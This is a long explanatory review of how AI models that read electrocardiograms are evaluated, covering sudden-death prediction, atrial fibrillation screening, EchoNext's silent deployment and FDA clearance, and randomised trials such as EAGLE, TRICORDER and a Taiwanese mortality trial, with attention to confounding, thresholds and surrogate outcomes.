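In their first submission, the researchers flagged the riskiest 1.8% of ECGs in each country. Another referee asked how a hospital could do this before it knew how risk was distributed among its patients. The team switched to an absolute threshold, flagging anyone whose predicted risk of sudden death was at least 4.0% a year. They had chosen this cut-off in Sweden by looking at the control groups of defibrillator trials, whose median rate of sudden death was 4.9% a year. The flagged Swedes had a higher rate, 6.1%.

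A hospital can apply the 4.0% threshold to its first patient, but it cannot know in advance how many people the threshold will flag. In the earlier version, the threshold flagged 1.8% of ECGs in Sweden, 5.4% in Taiwan and 22.6% in the United States. Of the flagged Americans, 10.9% had a dangerous rhythm on record within a year, compared with 3.8% of all the Americans in the data. In the published analysis, the rate was 29.1% among the riskiest 2.2% of American ECGs. The network ranks American patients well, but no health system could consider defibrillators for almost a quarter of the people who have an ECG.

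The researchers take the American result as a sign that the threshold transfers well, because the observed rate of dangerous rhythms rose steadily with the predicted risk. But the threshold refers to sudden death, which the American test did not measure. On average, the network predicted a 2.9% risk of sudden death within a year for the Americans, almost six times the Swedish average. They may have been in that much danger, or the network may have overestimated their risk because of differences in the patients or the equipment. The rate of dangerous rhythms could rise steadily with predicted risk in either case. The Taiwanese data cannot show which explanation is right either, since the share of people in that dataset who had an arrest depended on how many controls it included.

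Other teams cannot yet run the missing test, because the researchers have not released the network's weights. When a referee objected, the team replied that it was unsure how European privacy law would apply. The team did publish its code. Anyone can also look for the waveform feature that a second model drew from the network's predictions, but that feature alone is much less predictive than the network. Obermeyer co-founded Dandelion Health, which maintains the American data.

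Independent groups have trained networks for similar purposes. Holmstrom, Chugh and colleagues (2024), in *An ECG-based artificial intelligence model for assessment of sudden cardiac death risk*, developed one from the earlier ECGs of 1,796 people in and around Portland, Oregon, who had died suddenly outside hospital. Investigators had identified these cases as they occurred, so the study did not depend on old death certificates. UW Medicine's *AI models comb patient data to predict cardiac-arrest risk* (2026) describes models that combine ECGs with health records to identify people at elevated risk in the general population. This work makes it more plausible that ECGs contain information about sudden death, but it does not test the Swedish network's threshold or predictions.

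### The placebo test

Old age, cancer and kidney failure can all leave traces in an ECG. A network that recognised frail people would predict sudden deaths fairly well, since frail people are more likely to die of most causes. It would be bad at identifying who should get a defibrillator, because defibrillators can only prevent deaths from dangerous heart rhythms.

To find out whether their network was doing this, the researchers ran what they called a placebo test, checking whether it could predict an outcome it should not be able to predict. The Taiwanese dataset suited this test because investigators had established whether each cardiac arrest began with an arrhythmia or had a different cause. A network that detected frailty should predict both kinds of arrest about equally well, but one that detected arrhythmia risk should fail to predict the arrests with other causes.

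The earlier version reported an AUC of 0.769 for the arrhythmic arrests and 0.585 for the others, the placebo outcome, where guessing would give 0.5. The difference was statistically significant, so the network did not merely detect frailty. But the 95% confidence interval for the placebo outcome was 0.545 to 0.662, which excludes 0.5, so the network probably did pick up some general illness, or the investigators misjudged some of the causes.

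The test is also limited in scope because it compared two kinds of cardiac arrest in one group of emergency patients, and would leave out most people who die of cancer or a stroke. Obermeyer and Gossen partly address this with figures from the earlier Swedish analysis. After adjustment for age and sex, the flagged patients' yearly rate of sudden death was 5.4 percentage points higher than other patients', and their rate of death from any cause was 23.7 points higher. More than three-quarters of the additional deaths among flagged patients were therefore not recorded as sudden cardiac deaths.

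The network was still better at picking out sudden deaths than deaths overall, relative to how common each is. Flagged patients had about 13 times the baseline rate of sudden death and five to six times the baseline rate of death overall. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) calls such patients otherwise healthy, but that is wrong about the group as a whole, because many of them were seriously ill in other ways. A defibrillator would not have prevented most of their deaths, unless the death certificates omitted a great many fatal arrhythmias.

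A referee noticed a related pattern in Sweden. As predicted risk rose, sudden deaths increased faster than recorded dangerous rhythms, which could mean that the highest-risk group included more deaths that a defibrillator would not have prevented. The researchers replied that when a patient dies suddenly at home, there is usually no recording of the rhythm. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation where doctors were about 10% less likely to catch the rhythm in the riskiest tenth of patients, so missing records are a possible explanation, though not a confirmed one. They agreed to mention both possibilities in the paper.

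### The estimated benefit of defibrillators

Some of the flagged Swedes already had a defibrillator, and according to the published study they died suddenly 54.4% less often than expected. Obermeyer and Gossen's figures, which come from the earlier version, show how the researchers arrived at such an estimate. They fitted a regression, a formula that divides the yearly risk of sudden death into parts:

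- The baseline risk was 0.44%.
- A flagged ECG added 5.41 percentage points.
- Having a defibrillator added 0.54 points, presumably because doctors give the device to people they are worried about.
- Having both subtracted 3.43 points.

Without the last term, a flagged patient with a defibrillator would have an expected risk of 0.44 + 5.41 + 0.54 = 6.39%. The actual rate was 3.43 points lower, or 53.7% lower (3.43 / 6.39), which is close to the published figure.

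The calculation is accurate only if the expected risk is accurate. Doctors chose who got a defibrillator, and they may have passed over patients who seemed too ill to benefit. The flagged patients with a device would then have been healthier than those without one, and would have died less often even if the device did nothing. One referee asked for a clearer warning about such differences, and the researchers added it.

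They also had a good argument in their defence. When they applied the same method to patients with a low ejection fraction, for whom randomised trials have measured the benefit of defibrillators, their estimate came close to the trials' results. This is some reason to trust the method for patients in whom the benefit has not been measured.

But the same regression table gives a reason to doubt that this trust extends to the flagged patients. A defibrillator should lower deaths from all causes by roughly the number of sudden deaths it prevents. Among patients with a low ejection fraction, the two differences were similar, with sudden deaths 1.9 percentage points lower and deaths overall 2.5 points lower for those with defibrillators. Among patients with a flagged ECG, sudden deaths were 3.4 points lower, but deaths overall were 13.7 points lower. The device can hardly account for the other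 ten points unless Swedish death certificates attribute most fatal arrhythmias to other causes. More likely, the flagged patients who received defibrillators were healthier to begin with, in which case the 54.4% may also be too high.

No trial has yet tested implanting defibrillators based on this network's predictions, so nobody knows how many flagged patients the devices would save, or how many they would harm through surgery and unnecessary shocks. The evidence does not support Obermeyer's statement to Congress that AI could have prevented hundreds of sudden deaths by the end of the session. He acknowledged in the same testimony that only a randomised trial can show how an AI tool affects patients' health.

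Obermeyer was more cautious with Scientific American. He would not suggest getting a defibrillator just because the network rates an ECG as high risk. For now, he recommends using the network to decide who should have further tests, which doctors could order without believing its prediction. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist who worked on the Portland model and had no part in the Swedish study, told the magazine that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to choose candidates for the device.

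## Testing flagged patients prospectively

An archive contains only the tests that doctors happened to order. In a prospective study, researchers record the network's predictions before testing patients, so they can choose whom to test. If they test both flagged and unflagged people, they learn how many cases the network misses and how many of its flags are false.

Recording the prediction first also prevents later information from influencing it. Some archived ECGs were taken after the patient was diagnosed, when she may already have been taking a drug that alters the tracing, and a network can score well by recognising the drug's effect. This cannot happen if the patient has not yet been diagnosed, and researchers cannot adjust the threshold to fit results they do not yet have.

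### Atrial fibrillation behind a normal rhythm

In 2019 Zachi Attia and his Mayo colleagues published a neural network in *The Lancet* for identifying patients with atrial fibrillation from ECGs recorded during normal rhythm. This might work because, as *Artificial Intelligence–driven Detection, Mapping, and Personalized Therapy for Atrial Fibrillation* explains, the disorder often develops from disease in the muscle of the heart's upper chambers, and that disease may leave faint traces in the ECG between episodes.

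The team had records of 180,922 patients and kept 36,280 of them for the final test, according to *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*. Of these, 3,051 (8.4%) had verified atrial fibrillation. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* gives an AUC of 0.87, a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 79.5%. At a prevalence of 8.4%, about 26% of the flagged patients had atrial fibrillation on record, and about 6,800 did not.

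Nobody can tell from the records how many of those 6,800 alarms were false, because an unrecorded episode leaves no diagnosis. Longer follow-up only partly solves this. *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG* counted patients as free of the disorder only if they had at least 1,095 days of follow-up, and still warned that some might have had the disorder without it being detected.

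The BEAGLE study, led by Peter Noseworthy of Mayo, looked for undetected episodes of atrial fibrillation. *Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm* (2022) reports that 1,003 people with risk factors for stroke but no known atrial fibrillation wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days, with an average of 22. All had recently had an ECG in routine care, which the network used to sort them into high-risk and low-risk groups. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence algorithm may increase atrial fibrillation detection rate in ambulatory setting* reports that the threshold between the groups, an output of 0.11, came from an earlier study. An episode had to last more than 30 seconds to count.

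| | High risk | Low risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who wore a monitor | 633 | 370 |
| Atrial fibrillation found during monitoring | 48 (7.6%) | 6 (1.6%) |
| Diagnosed within about ten months, with monitoring | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Diagnosed within about ten months, matched usual care | 3.6% | 0.9% |

The odds of finding atrial fibrillation were about five times higher in the high-risk group (odds ratio 4.98, 95% confidence interval 2.11 to 11.75). Both groups wore the monitor, so the difference did not arise because doctors looked harder at the patients who worried them. The network could not have been recognising treatment for atrial fibrillation, because no participant had been diagnosed with it. The result is much better evidence than the archive could provide that a normal-looking ECG contains information about the disorder.

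The practical gain was smaller than the odds ratio suggests, because the network put 63% of the participants in the high-risk group. Monitoring everyone took about 19 monitors per case found, while monitoring only the high-risk group would have taken 13 and missed 6 of the 54 cases. Of the 633 high-risk people, 585 had no recorded episode. Some of them may have had one after they took the monitor off, but BEAGLE at least checked each of them for a few weeks.

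A smaller Japanese study, *AI‐ECG for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, had a similar design but a less certain result. All 362 participants wore a monitor for seven days, and 11 turned out to have atrial fibrillation. The odds of having it were nine times higher outside the low-risk group than in it, but that comparison included people the network could not rate because their ECG did not show a normal rhythm. Without them, the odds ratio fell to 4.89, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 27.1, which is compatible with no difference.

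#### The comparison with usual care

BEAGLE also compared its participants with 1,003 eligible people who had not enrolled and who received ordinary care. The researchers matched each participant with a non-participant who had a similar *propensity score*, an estimate of how likely a person was to be in the study, based on their recorded characteristics.

In the high-risk group, monitoring was associated with a rise in atrial fibrillation diagnoses from 3.6% to 10.6%. Most of this rise may be due to the monitors, which would find some cases in any group of 74-year-olds (the participants' average age). The network's contribution is reflected in the difference between the two groups. Diagnoses rose by 7 percentage points among high-risk people but only 1.5 points among low-risk people, and the smaller rise could easily have been due to chance.

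Matching can balance only what is in the records. Someone who agrees to wear a monitor for a month may have felt palpitations that she never mentioned to a doctor, or may see doctors more often than her matched control does. Assigning people to monitoring at random would have evened out such differences on average. The comparison between high-risk and low-risk participants is less prone to this problem because everyone in it had volunteered.

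### EchoNext and silent deployment

EchoNext, the network that flagged the man with the asthma diagnosis in New York, screens for structural heart disease, a broad term for faults in the heart's valves, walls, chambers or muscle. Its main output covers conditions including an ejection fraction of 45% or less, thickened walls, moderate or severe valve disease and high pressure in the lung arteries. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Can AI Detect Hidden Heart Disease?* (2025) reports that the training data contained more than 1.2 million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from 230,000 patients. The hospital later gave a figure of 700,000 pairs, also from 230,000 patients, which may exclude the pairs that the developers reserved for testing.

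In their 2025 *Nature* study, EchoNext's developers first compared the model with 13 cardiologists on 150 archived ECGs. The cardiologists saw the tracing, its standard measurements and the patient's age and sex, then read the same ECGs again with EchoNext's score on the screen. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart* (Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues, 2026), which two of EchoNext's developers co-wrote, gives the results.

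| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoNext alone | 77.3% | 72.6% | 80.7% |
| Cardiologists with EchoNext's score | 69.2% | 64.7% | 72.4% |
| Cardiologists alone | 64.0% | 61.1% | 66.1% |

EchoNext was right in 77.3% of cases and found 72.6% of the structural heart problems, but the hospital's announcement said it had found 77% of them. The percentages imply that 62 of the 150 patients had the disease. Someone who called every ECG healthy would therefore have been right 59% of the time, and the cardiologists did only slightly better, at 64%. That fits the premise that people cannot see most of this disease in an ECG. The comparison does not show that EchoNext beats a cardiologist who has met the patient, because the cardiologists in this test had no medical history and could not examine anyone.

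The cardiologists improved when they saw EchoNext's score, though part of the improvement could have come from reading the ECG a second time. They would have done even better by copying EchoNext's answer, because they were wrong more often than right when they disagreed with it.

To test EchoNext prospectively, its developers ran it on nearly 85,000 patients who were having an ECG and had never had an echocardiogram, without telling the patients' doctors. Such a *silent deployment* tests a network on a hospital's actual patients and machines without affecting anyone's care. It also keeps the network's flags from biasing the test. If the doctors had seen the flags, they would have sent more flagged patients for a scan and so found more disease among them, even if EchoNext had been no better than chance.

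EchoNext flagged more than 7,500 people, or 9%. Over the next year, 55% of them had their first echocardiogram, and nearly three-quarters of those scans showed structural heart disease, about twice the usual rate for a first echocardiogram. Doctors therefore found roughly 3,000 cases among the flagged patients without help from EchoNext. For these patients, an alarm could at best have led to an earlier diagnosis.

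Additional diagnoses could only come from the roughly 3,400 flagged people whom nobody scanned. NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that scanning them might have revealed about 2,000 more cases, although its rounded percentages imply closer to 2,500. Both numbers depend on these people being as likely to be ill as the ones doctors chose to scan, which is doubtful.

The year of follow-up could also make some false alarms in the silent deployment look correct. Isleyen and Bulut (2026) point out in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, a letter about a different EchoNext study, that a scan many months after the ECG may show disease that developed after the ECG.

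Since doctors decided who had a scan, the silent deployment also could not show how much disease EchoNext missed. The DISCOVERY pilot trial was better suited to that because participants had an echocardiogram whether an AI had rated their risk high or low. However, researchers scored them with EchoNext only afterward. This is a fair test if the network was already final and had never trained on those patients, but outsiders have to take that on trust, as they do with Obermeyer's locked data. Scoring patients afterward also doesn't test the steps between a live alarm and a scan.

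Scanning people with low scores is expensive, and some prospective studies don't do it. In the Mayo trial *A Study of Electrocardiogram and Focused Cardiac Ultrasound* (listed on Clinical Trials Finder), participants get an ultrasound only if the AI-ECG is positive, so the researchers will be able to count false alarms but not missed cases.

### What the FDA cleared

The US Food and Drug Administration cleared EchoNext on June 8, 2026, because it considered the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, a program that looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in ECGs. Clearance did not require evidence that patients live longer or feel better, and the summary the FDA (2026) published with its decision contains none.

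It rests instead on data from 102,219 patients in four American and Canadian health systems who had an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days of each other. The summary calls these data "retrospective" in one place and "prospectively enrolled" in another. Either way, all the patients had an echocardiogram in ordinary care, and 34.8% of them had structural heart disease. EchoNext met targets the company had set beforehand, with a sensitivity of 73.7% and a specificity of 75.2%. About 62% of the patients it flagged had the disease, but it missed about 9,300 of the 35,548 who did.

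Results varied by condition. EchoNext detected 80% of weak left ventricles but only 55% of cases of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The company also calculated that if 5% of patients had a leaking valve, rather than the 16% in the study, the positive predictive value for that condition would fall from 42% to 16%.

Doctors may therefore use EchoNext to pick out patients for follow-up, but not to make or confirm a diagnosis. They may not use a negative result as a reason to skip follow-up. The last restriction is sensible because about 15% of the patients EchoNext did not flag had the disease.

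Pierre Elias is chief executive of the company that obtained the clearance, and NewYork-Presbyterian has invested in it, so an independent test is welcome. The developers made one possible by releasing a version called EchoNext-Mini. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, ran it on 45,878 patients of a Boston hospital and got an AUC of 0.79, against 0.82 on the developers' own test set. The result barely changed when they required the scan to follow the electrocardiogram within 30 days, so the delay that Isleyen and Bulut worry about mattered little here. However, the test still included only patients who had been sent for a scan.

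Trials such as SAGE, which tests AI-guided screening in emergency departments, can show whether EchoNext helps people whom no doctor would have sent for a scan. The man with the asthma diagnosis was a SAGE participant. He received a heart transplant six months after the scan, and NewYork-Presbyterian presents his case as an example of what the tool can do. The case shows that an alarm can lead to a scan and then to treatment, but not how often that happens or how many other patients had a needless scan. EchoNext reached the market before trials had shown how its alarms affect patients. The hospital said its emergency-department trials were continuing when it announced the clearance in June 2026, and SAGE has yet to report results.

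### Confirming a flag before acting on it

BEAGLE and EchoNext both rely on a cheap, safe test that can confirm an alarm before anyone is treated. A cardiologist who gets an alarm from EchoNext cannot judge from the ECG whether it is right. She only has to decide whether the chance of disease is high enough to justify an ultrasound. The ultrasound then shows whether the patient has the disease, so she doesn't have to rely on the network to decide on treatment.

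How accurate the alarms must be depends on the cost of checking them. Suppose that a scan costs C, counting money, time and worry, and that finding a case is worth B in the same units. Following up an alarm is worthwhile on average if

positive predictive value > C / B.

If finding one case is worth 20 scans, a network whose alarms are right 6% of the time is good enough. C is fairly easy to estimate, but B is much harder because it depends on what treatment achieves. More diagnoses may not improve health. In a trial described by the European Society of Cardiology, 14-day heart monitoring raised diagnoses of atrial fibrillation by 52% but did not significantly reduce hospital admissions for stroke.

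A confirmatory test also makes some of a network's faults nearly harmless. Otabor and colleagues found that EchoNext-Mini gave their patients an average probability of 40% for aortic stenosis, when only 5% had it. A doctor who took those probabilities literally would greatly overestimate her patients' risk, but the model's ranking was still useful for choosing whom to scan. If the hospital had scanned only the tenth of patients with the highest overall scores, 90% of the scans would have found structural heart disease, compared with 47% for patients picked at random.

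The arrangement fails if the scan never takes place. *Patient and Clinician Perceptions of a Deep Learning Model for Automated Screening* (Peck, Tabuena and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 102 emergency patients at one hospital and found that 84% were comfortable with a call after their visit to schedule an ultrasound that an AI had recommended. Of the 52 clinicians surveyed, 95% had concerns about patient follow-up. Emergency doctors rarely see a patient again, so someone else has to call the patient and schedule the scan.

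It also protects only the people whom the network flags. How much that matters depends on how a hospital uses the network. Otabor and colleagues report that EchoNext's developers distinguish two uses. As a safety net, the network adds scans for people who would otherwise have had none, so a patient it misses is no worse off than without it, as long as doctors don't become less vigilant when it flags nothing. As a gatekeeper, its result determines whether a patient whom a doctor wanted to scan gets the scan, so a miss can deprive the patient of a diagnosis they would otherwise have received.

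Some predictions, such as sudden death within a year, have no confirmatory test. Further tests for a scarred heart or a worrying rhythm may raise or lower the estimate, but a doctor considering a defibrillator still has to act on a probability. In other cases a test exists but takes too long, because the patient needs treatment within minutes, or is as dangerous as the treatment, as some biopsies are. Doctors then have to use the network's estimate directly in deciding whether to treat. An exaggerated 40% can then do harm, so doctors need evidence that patients with such an estimate do better when doctors act on it.

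## Randomised trials of acting on the predictions

A network's prediction can be correct without helping the patient. After the network correctly flags a weak heart, the alert has to reach a clinician, the clinician has to order a scan, the patient has to turn up for it, a doctor has to prescribe treatment, and the treatment has to work. If each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of correct flags would help anyone (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). An AUC doesn't measure whether any of these steps succeed. Even when they all do, the patient gains nothing if her doctor was about to find the problem anyway.

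A randomised trial tests the network, the alert, the clinician and the treatment together. Researchers randomly choose which patients' clinicians see the network's outputs, then compare the two groups' outcomes. In a large trial, randomisation makes the groups similar on average, even in characteristics nobody recorded. If the patients whose clinicians saw the outputs do better, the most likely reason is that the clinicians had them. The researchers can conclude this without knowing what the network detects in an ECG or whether any particular alert was right.

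Researchers have to decide whether to randomise individual patients or whole teams. A doctor who gets alerts about half of her patients may become more watchful with the other half, which would hide part of the effect. Randomising whole teams or clinics, called cluster randomisation, mostly prevents this. But the same few clinicians make the decisions for all of a team's patients, so a cluster trial yields less information than its number of patients suggests.

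### Alerts in primary care

EAGLE tested the Mayo network for low ejection fraction in Minnesota and Wisconsin between August 2019 and March 2020. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* reports that the researchers randomised 120 primary care teams. The 181 clinicians in the intervention arm could see the network's results, while the 177 in the control arm could not. During the trial, 22,641 adults without known heart failure had an ECG in routine care. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports that the network processed all of these ECGs, so the researchers knew which control patients it would have flagged.

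Within 90 days, 2.1% of patients in the intervention arm were newly diagnosed with an ejection fraction of 50% or less, compared with 1.6% in the control arm. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) gives an odds ratio of 1.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.08 to 1.61. When Mayo Clinic announced the result, it described the difference between the arms as five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

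In the whole intervention arm, this came to about 58 people. If early treatment saved one in ten of them over the next few years, that would be about six lives among 11,573 patients, far too few for a trial of this size to detect. Most trials of AI-ECG therefore count diagnoses, although a diagnosis is only a surrogate outcome, and cardiologists have drawn wrong conclusions from surrogate outcomes before.

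The network flagged 6% of the patients. In the intervention arm, 49.6% of the flagged patients had an echocardiogram. In the control arm, 38.1% of the patients whom the network would have flagged had one anyway. The alerts therefore led to an additional scan for only about 11 or 12 of every 100 flagged patients.

For every 100 flagged patients, the alerts led to 11.5 more scans and 5 more diagnoses, so about four in ten of the extra scans found a low ejection fraction. The rate was about the same for scans that control doctors ordered on their own initiative. EchoNext's developers could only guess how ill their unscanned flagged patients were. EAGLE's randomisation allows a rough estimate, but only for patients who were scanned because of an alert. The half who were never scanned may have been healthier.

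#### Why clinicians ignored alerts

Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, interviewed 29 clinicians from the teams that had followed the alerts most and least often. The alerts came by email, separately from the patient's health record, with reminders if the clinician did nothing. Alerts went to the patient's primary care clinician even if someone in an emergency department had ordered the ECG, so some recipients didn't know whether they were supposed to act. An alert that arrived between appointments could mean an extra half-hour phone call to tell someone who felt well that a computer had flagged possible heart failure. Clinicians also worried about sending patients for a scan that could cost several thousand dollars.

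Some of the ignored alerts were probably not worth following. One clinician got an alert about a patient with end-stage liver failure. Another got several about people with known heart disease and "started almost disregarding" the alerts. The interviewers found no prominent difference between teams that followed the alerts and teams that didn't, which suggests that both faced much the same obstacles.

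A later Mayo Clinic analysis found that clinicians who followed the alerts most often were twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction as those who followed them least. Diagnoses would not necessarily double if everyone complied, because clinicians were randomly assigned to receive alerts but chose whether to follow them. Those who followed them tended to have less experience with complex patients, and their patients may have differed too.

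### Fewer scans, more diagnoses

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a different network on the wards of a Taiwanese hospital. The trial assigned 13,631 inpatients, all under the care of non-cardiologists, to an alert group or a control group individually by medical record number. Within 30 days, doctors had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the controls (hazard ratio 1.50, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.03). The gain was similar to EAGLE's, but it came about differently.

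| Among flagged patients | EAGLE, with alerts | EAGLE, without | Taiwan, with alerts | Taiwan, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |
| Newly diagnosed | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| Share of scans that found a low ejection fraction | about 39% | about 38% | 34.2% | 20.2% |

In EAGLE, the alerts led to more scans of flagged patients. In Taiwan, doctors who received alerts scanned somewhat fewer flagged patients but found more disease. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerts prompted doctors to consult cardiologists, who then made better choices about whom to scan. Consultations among flagged patients did rise, from 23.5% to 29.3%, and patients who saw a cardiologist account for about 70% of the extra diagnoses. But the researchers looked into consultations only after noticing that scans had not increased, so this explanation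 still needs to be tested separately. Bollmann and colleagues accept the explanation. They attribute the difference between the trials to the setting, because doctors already watch hospital patients closely, while outpatients with a weak heart often go unnoticed.

The researchers also changed the trial's main outcome. They had registered a plan to recruit 84,000 patients at several hospitals and count ejection fractions of 35% or less over 90 days. They reported a single-hospital trial that counted ejection fractions of 50% or less over 30 days, and updated the registration in October 2024, more than a year after the last patients had entered. They disclose and explain these changes. Among flagged patients with an ejection fraction of 30% or less, doctors found 15 cases with the alerts and 17 without. The entire gain was in patients between 31% and 50%, for whom an early diagnosis is probably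 less urgent. The published figures do not show the result at the registered cut-off of 35%.

### Scanning everyone in the intervention group

Heart muscle disease in late pregnancy or after childbirth is unusually common in Nigeria, and doctors can easily mistake its symptoms for those of pregnancy. *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) randomised 1,232 pregnant women and new mothers at six Nigerian hospitals to AI screening or usual care. The screening used an ordinary twelve-lead ECG and a digital stethoscope that records heart sounds and a single-lead ECG.

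With the stethoscope, the trial identified an ejection fraction below 50% in 24 of 587 women (4.1%), compared with 12 of 608 (2.0%) in usual care (odds ratio 2.12, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 4.27). The twelve-lead AI-ECG found 20 cases (3.4%), but its odds ratio of 1.75 was not statistically significant (0.85 to 3.62). The trial is therefore weaker evidence for AI-ECG than its headline result suggests.

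A larger problem is that every woman in the intervention arm had an echocardiogram at the start, whatever the AI's output. No flagged woman missed her first scan because a clinician ignored the alert or she could not afford it, whereas half of the flagged patients in EAGLE had no scan. The researchers counted only cases that the AI had flagged, so that it got no credit for disease found by ultrasound alone, but this rule favoured frequent flagging. At the start of the trial, the stethoscope flagged 122 of 580 women, of whom 22 had the condition. A device that flagged all 580 would have scored slightly better, since it would also have caught the one woman whom the stethoscope missed. The trial shows that usual care overlooks many weak hearts and that the AI can find most of them, but it doesn't show how many diagnoses the AI would add in a hospital where someone has to order and pay for each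 scan.

More women died in the screened group, 12 compared with 3 (hazard ratio 4.20, 95% confidence interval 1.18 to 14.87). Most of the additional deaths had no known cause or had causes such as kidney failure or infection, and it is hard to see how an ultrasound scan could have contributed to them. Adedinsewo and colleagues suspect that they heard about a larger share of the deaths in this group. Nigeria has no national death register, so they learned of most deaths by telephone, and families who had met the study team more often may have been more willing to report a death. This is plausible, but with only 15 deaths, the difference could also be due to chance. Still, the trial provides no evidence that the additional diagnoses saved lives.

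### What happened when doctors stopped using the tool

EAGLE and the Taiwanese trial used software to analyse ECGs that patients were having anyway, whereas TRICORDER tested a tool that required more effort. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 UK general practices in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. Of these, 96 received AI stethoscopes and training, while the other 109 carried on as usual. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a single-lead ECG, which three algorithms check for signs of a weak heart, atrial fibrillation and valve disease.

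After a year, the practices with the stethoscopes had diagnosed no more heart failure than the others (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not rise significantly either.

This comparison is an *intention-to-treat analysis*, which means that the researchers compared the practices by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not the doctors used the device. A practice that never used its stethoscope still counted as part of the intervention arm, because only the assigned groups were alike at the start. Before a health service buys thousands of stethoscopes, it also needs to know the overall effect of handing them out, and this analysis estimates that effect because it includes patients whose doctors do not use them.

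The Nigerian trial shows how researchers can handle missing patients in such an analysis. Its main results left out 37 women who never completed the first visit. When the researchers included them and assumed all were healthy, the odds ratio for the stethoscope fell only from 2.12 to 2.04.

#### The comparison that chance did not make

Kelshiker and colleagues also compared patients examined with the AI stethoscope to similar patients from the control practices. The examined patients were diagnosed with heart failure 2.33 times as often, with atrial fibrillation 3.45 times as often and with valve disease 1.92 times as often. These figures come from StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), in which the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains why they are no longer randomised evidence.

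The trial randomised which practices received a stethoscope, but doctors chose which patients to examine with it. If they used it mainly on breathless patients, who are more likely than most to have heart failure, the examined group would have ended up with more diagnoses even if the device did nothing. The controls only had to have seen a doctor in person, for any reason. The researchers matched the groups on recorded characteristics, but this has the same weakness as BEAGLE's comparison with usual care. One of Lumley's readers pointed out that, according to the published paper, the examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease. The researchers could also link only about half of the examined patients to their health records, so the other half are missing from the comparison.

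The trial's numbers give some reason to doubt the higher figures. Doctors performed 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, so they examined at most 1.8% of them. If these patients had an average risk and the stethoscope multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33, diagnoses in the whole arm would have risen by about 2.4% (0.018 × 1.33). The trial could hardly have detected such a small rise. But doctors listen to the hearts of people they are worried about. If the examined patients were five times as likely as average to be diagnosed without the stethoscope, the same effect would have raised the total by about 12%, which the confidence interval rules out. So either doctors used the stethoscope on people at fairly ordinary risk, or it multiplied diagnoses by less than 2.33.

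Imperial Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* reports the investigators' explanation that the technology worked well but too many doctors did not use it consistently. It added steps to a busy clinic and did not connect properly with the practices' record systems. The low use is a fact, and it is enough to explain why the total didn't rise. It is much less certain that the technology worked well for those who used it, because the evidence comes from the non-randomised comparison.

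Lumley says that the researchers presented that comparison at a conference in August 2025, and that the BBC and the Guardian reported a success several months before the intention-to-treat result appeared. Eko Health, the manufacturer, also leads its announcement, *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), with the higher detection rates among examined patients.

The same mix-up can appear in systematic reviews. A review by Hadida Barzilai and colleagues describes an English trial in which an algorithm selected people for atrial fibrillation testing. Among high-risk people, doctors diagnosed the disorder or a related one in 5.63% of the intervention group and 4.93% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those who took the test, the figure was 9.41%. The review reports both comparisons in its text, but its summary of ECG trials cites only the odds ratio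 for those who took the test, as evidence of "enhanced arrhythmia diagnosis".

### A trial that counted deaths

In 2024 a Taiwanese team published a trial of AI-ECG with death as its primary outcome. None of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published before then had primarily aimed to reduce mortality, according to Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving*. The Taiwanese trial involved 15,965 patients and 39 physicians at two hospitals. It randomised patients individually, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*.

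The network used patients' ECGs to estimate their risk of dying. Physicians received an AI report and warning messages about high-risk patients in the intervention group, but not those in the control group. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports that 3.6% of the intervention group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

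The number of patients per death averted is 1 divided by the difference in risk:

1 / (0.043 − 0.036) = 1 / 0.007 ≈ 143.

If the result is right, using the system on 143 such patients prevents one death within three months. That would be a very good return on software that analyses a routine test, even counting the cost of the extra care.

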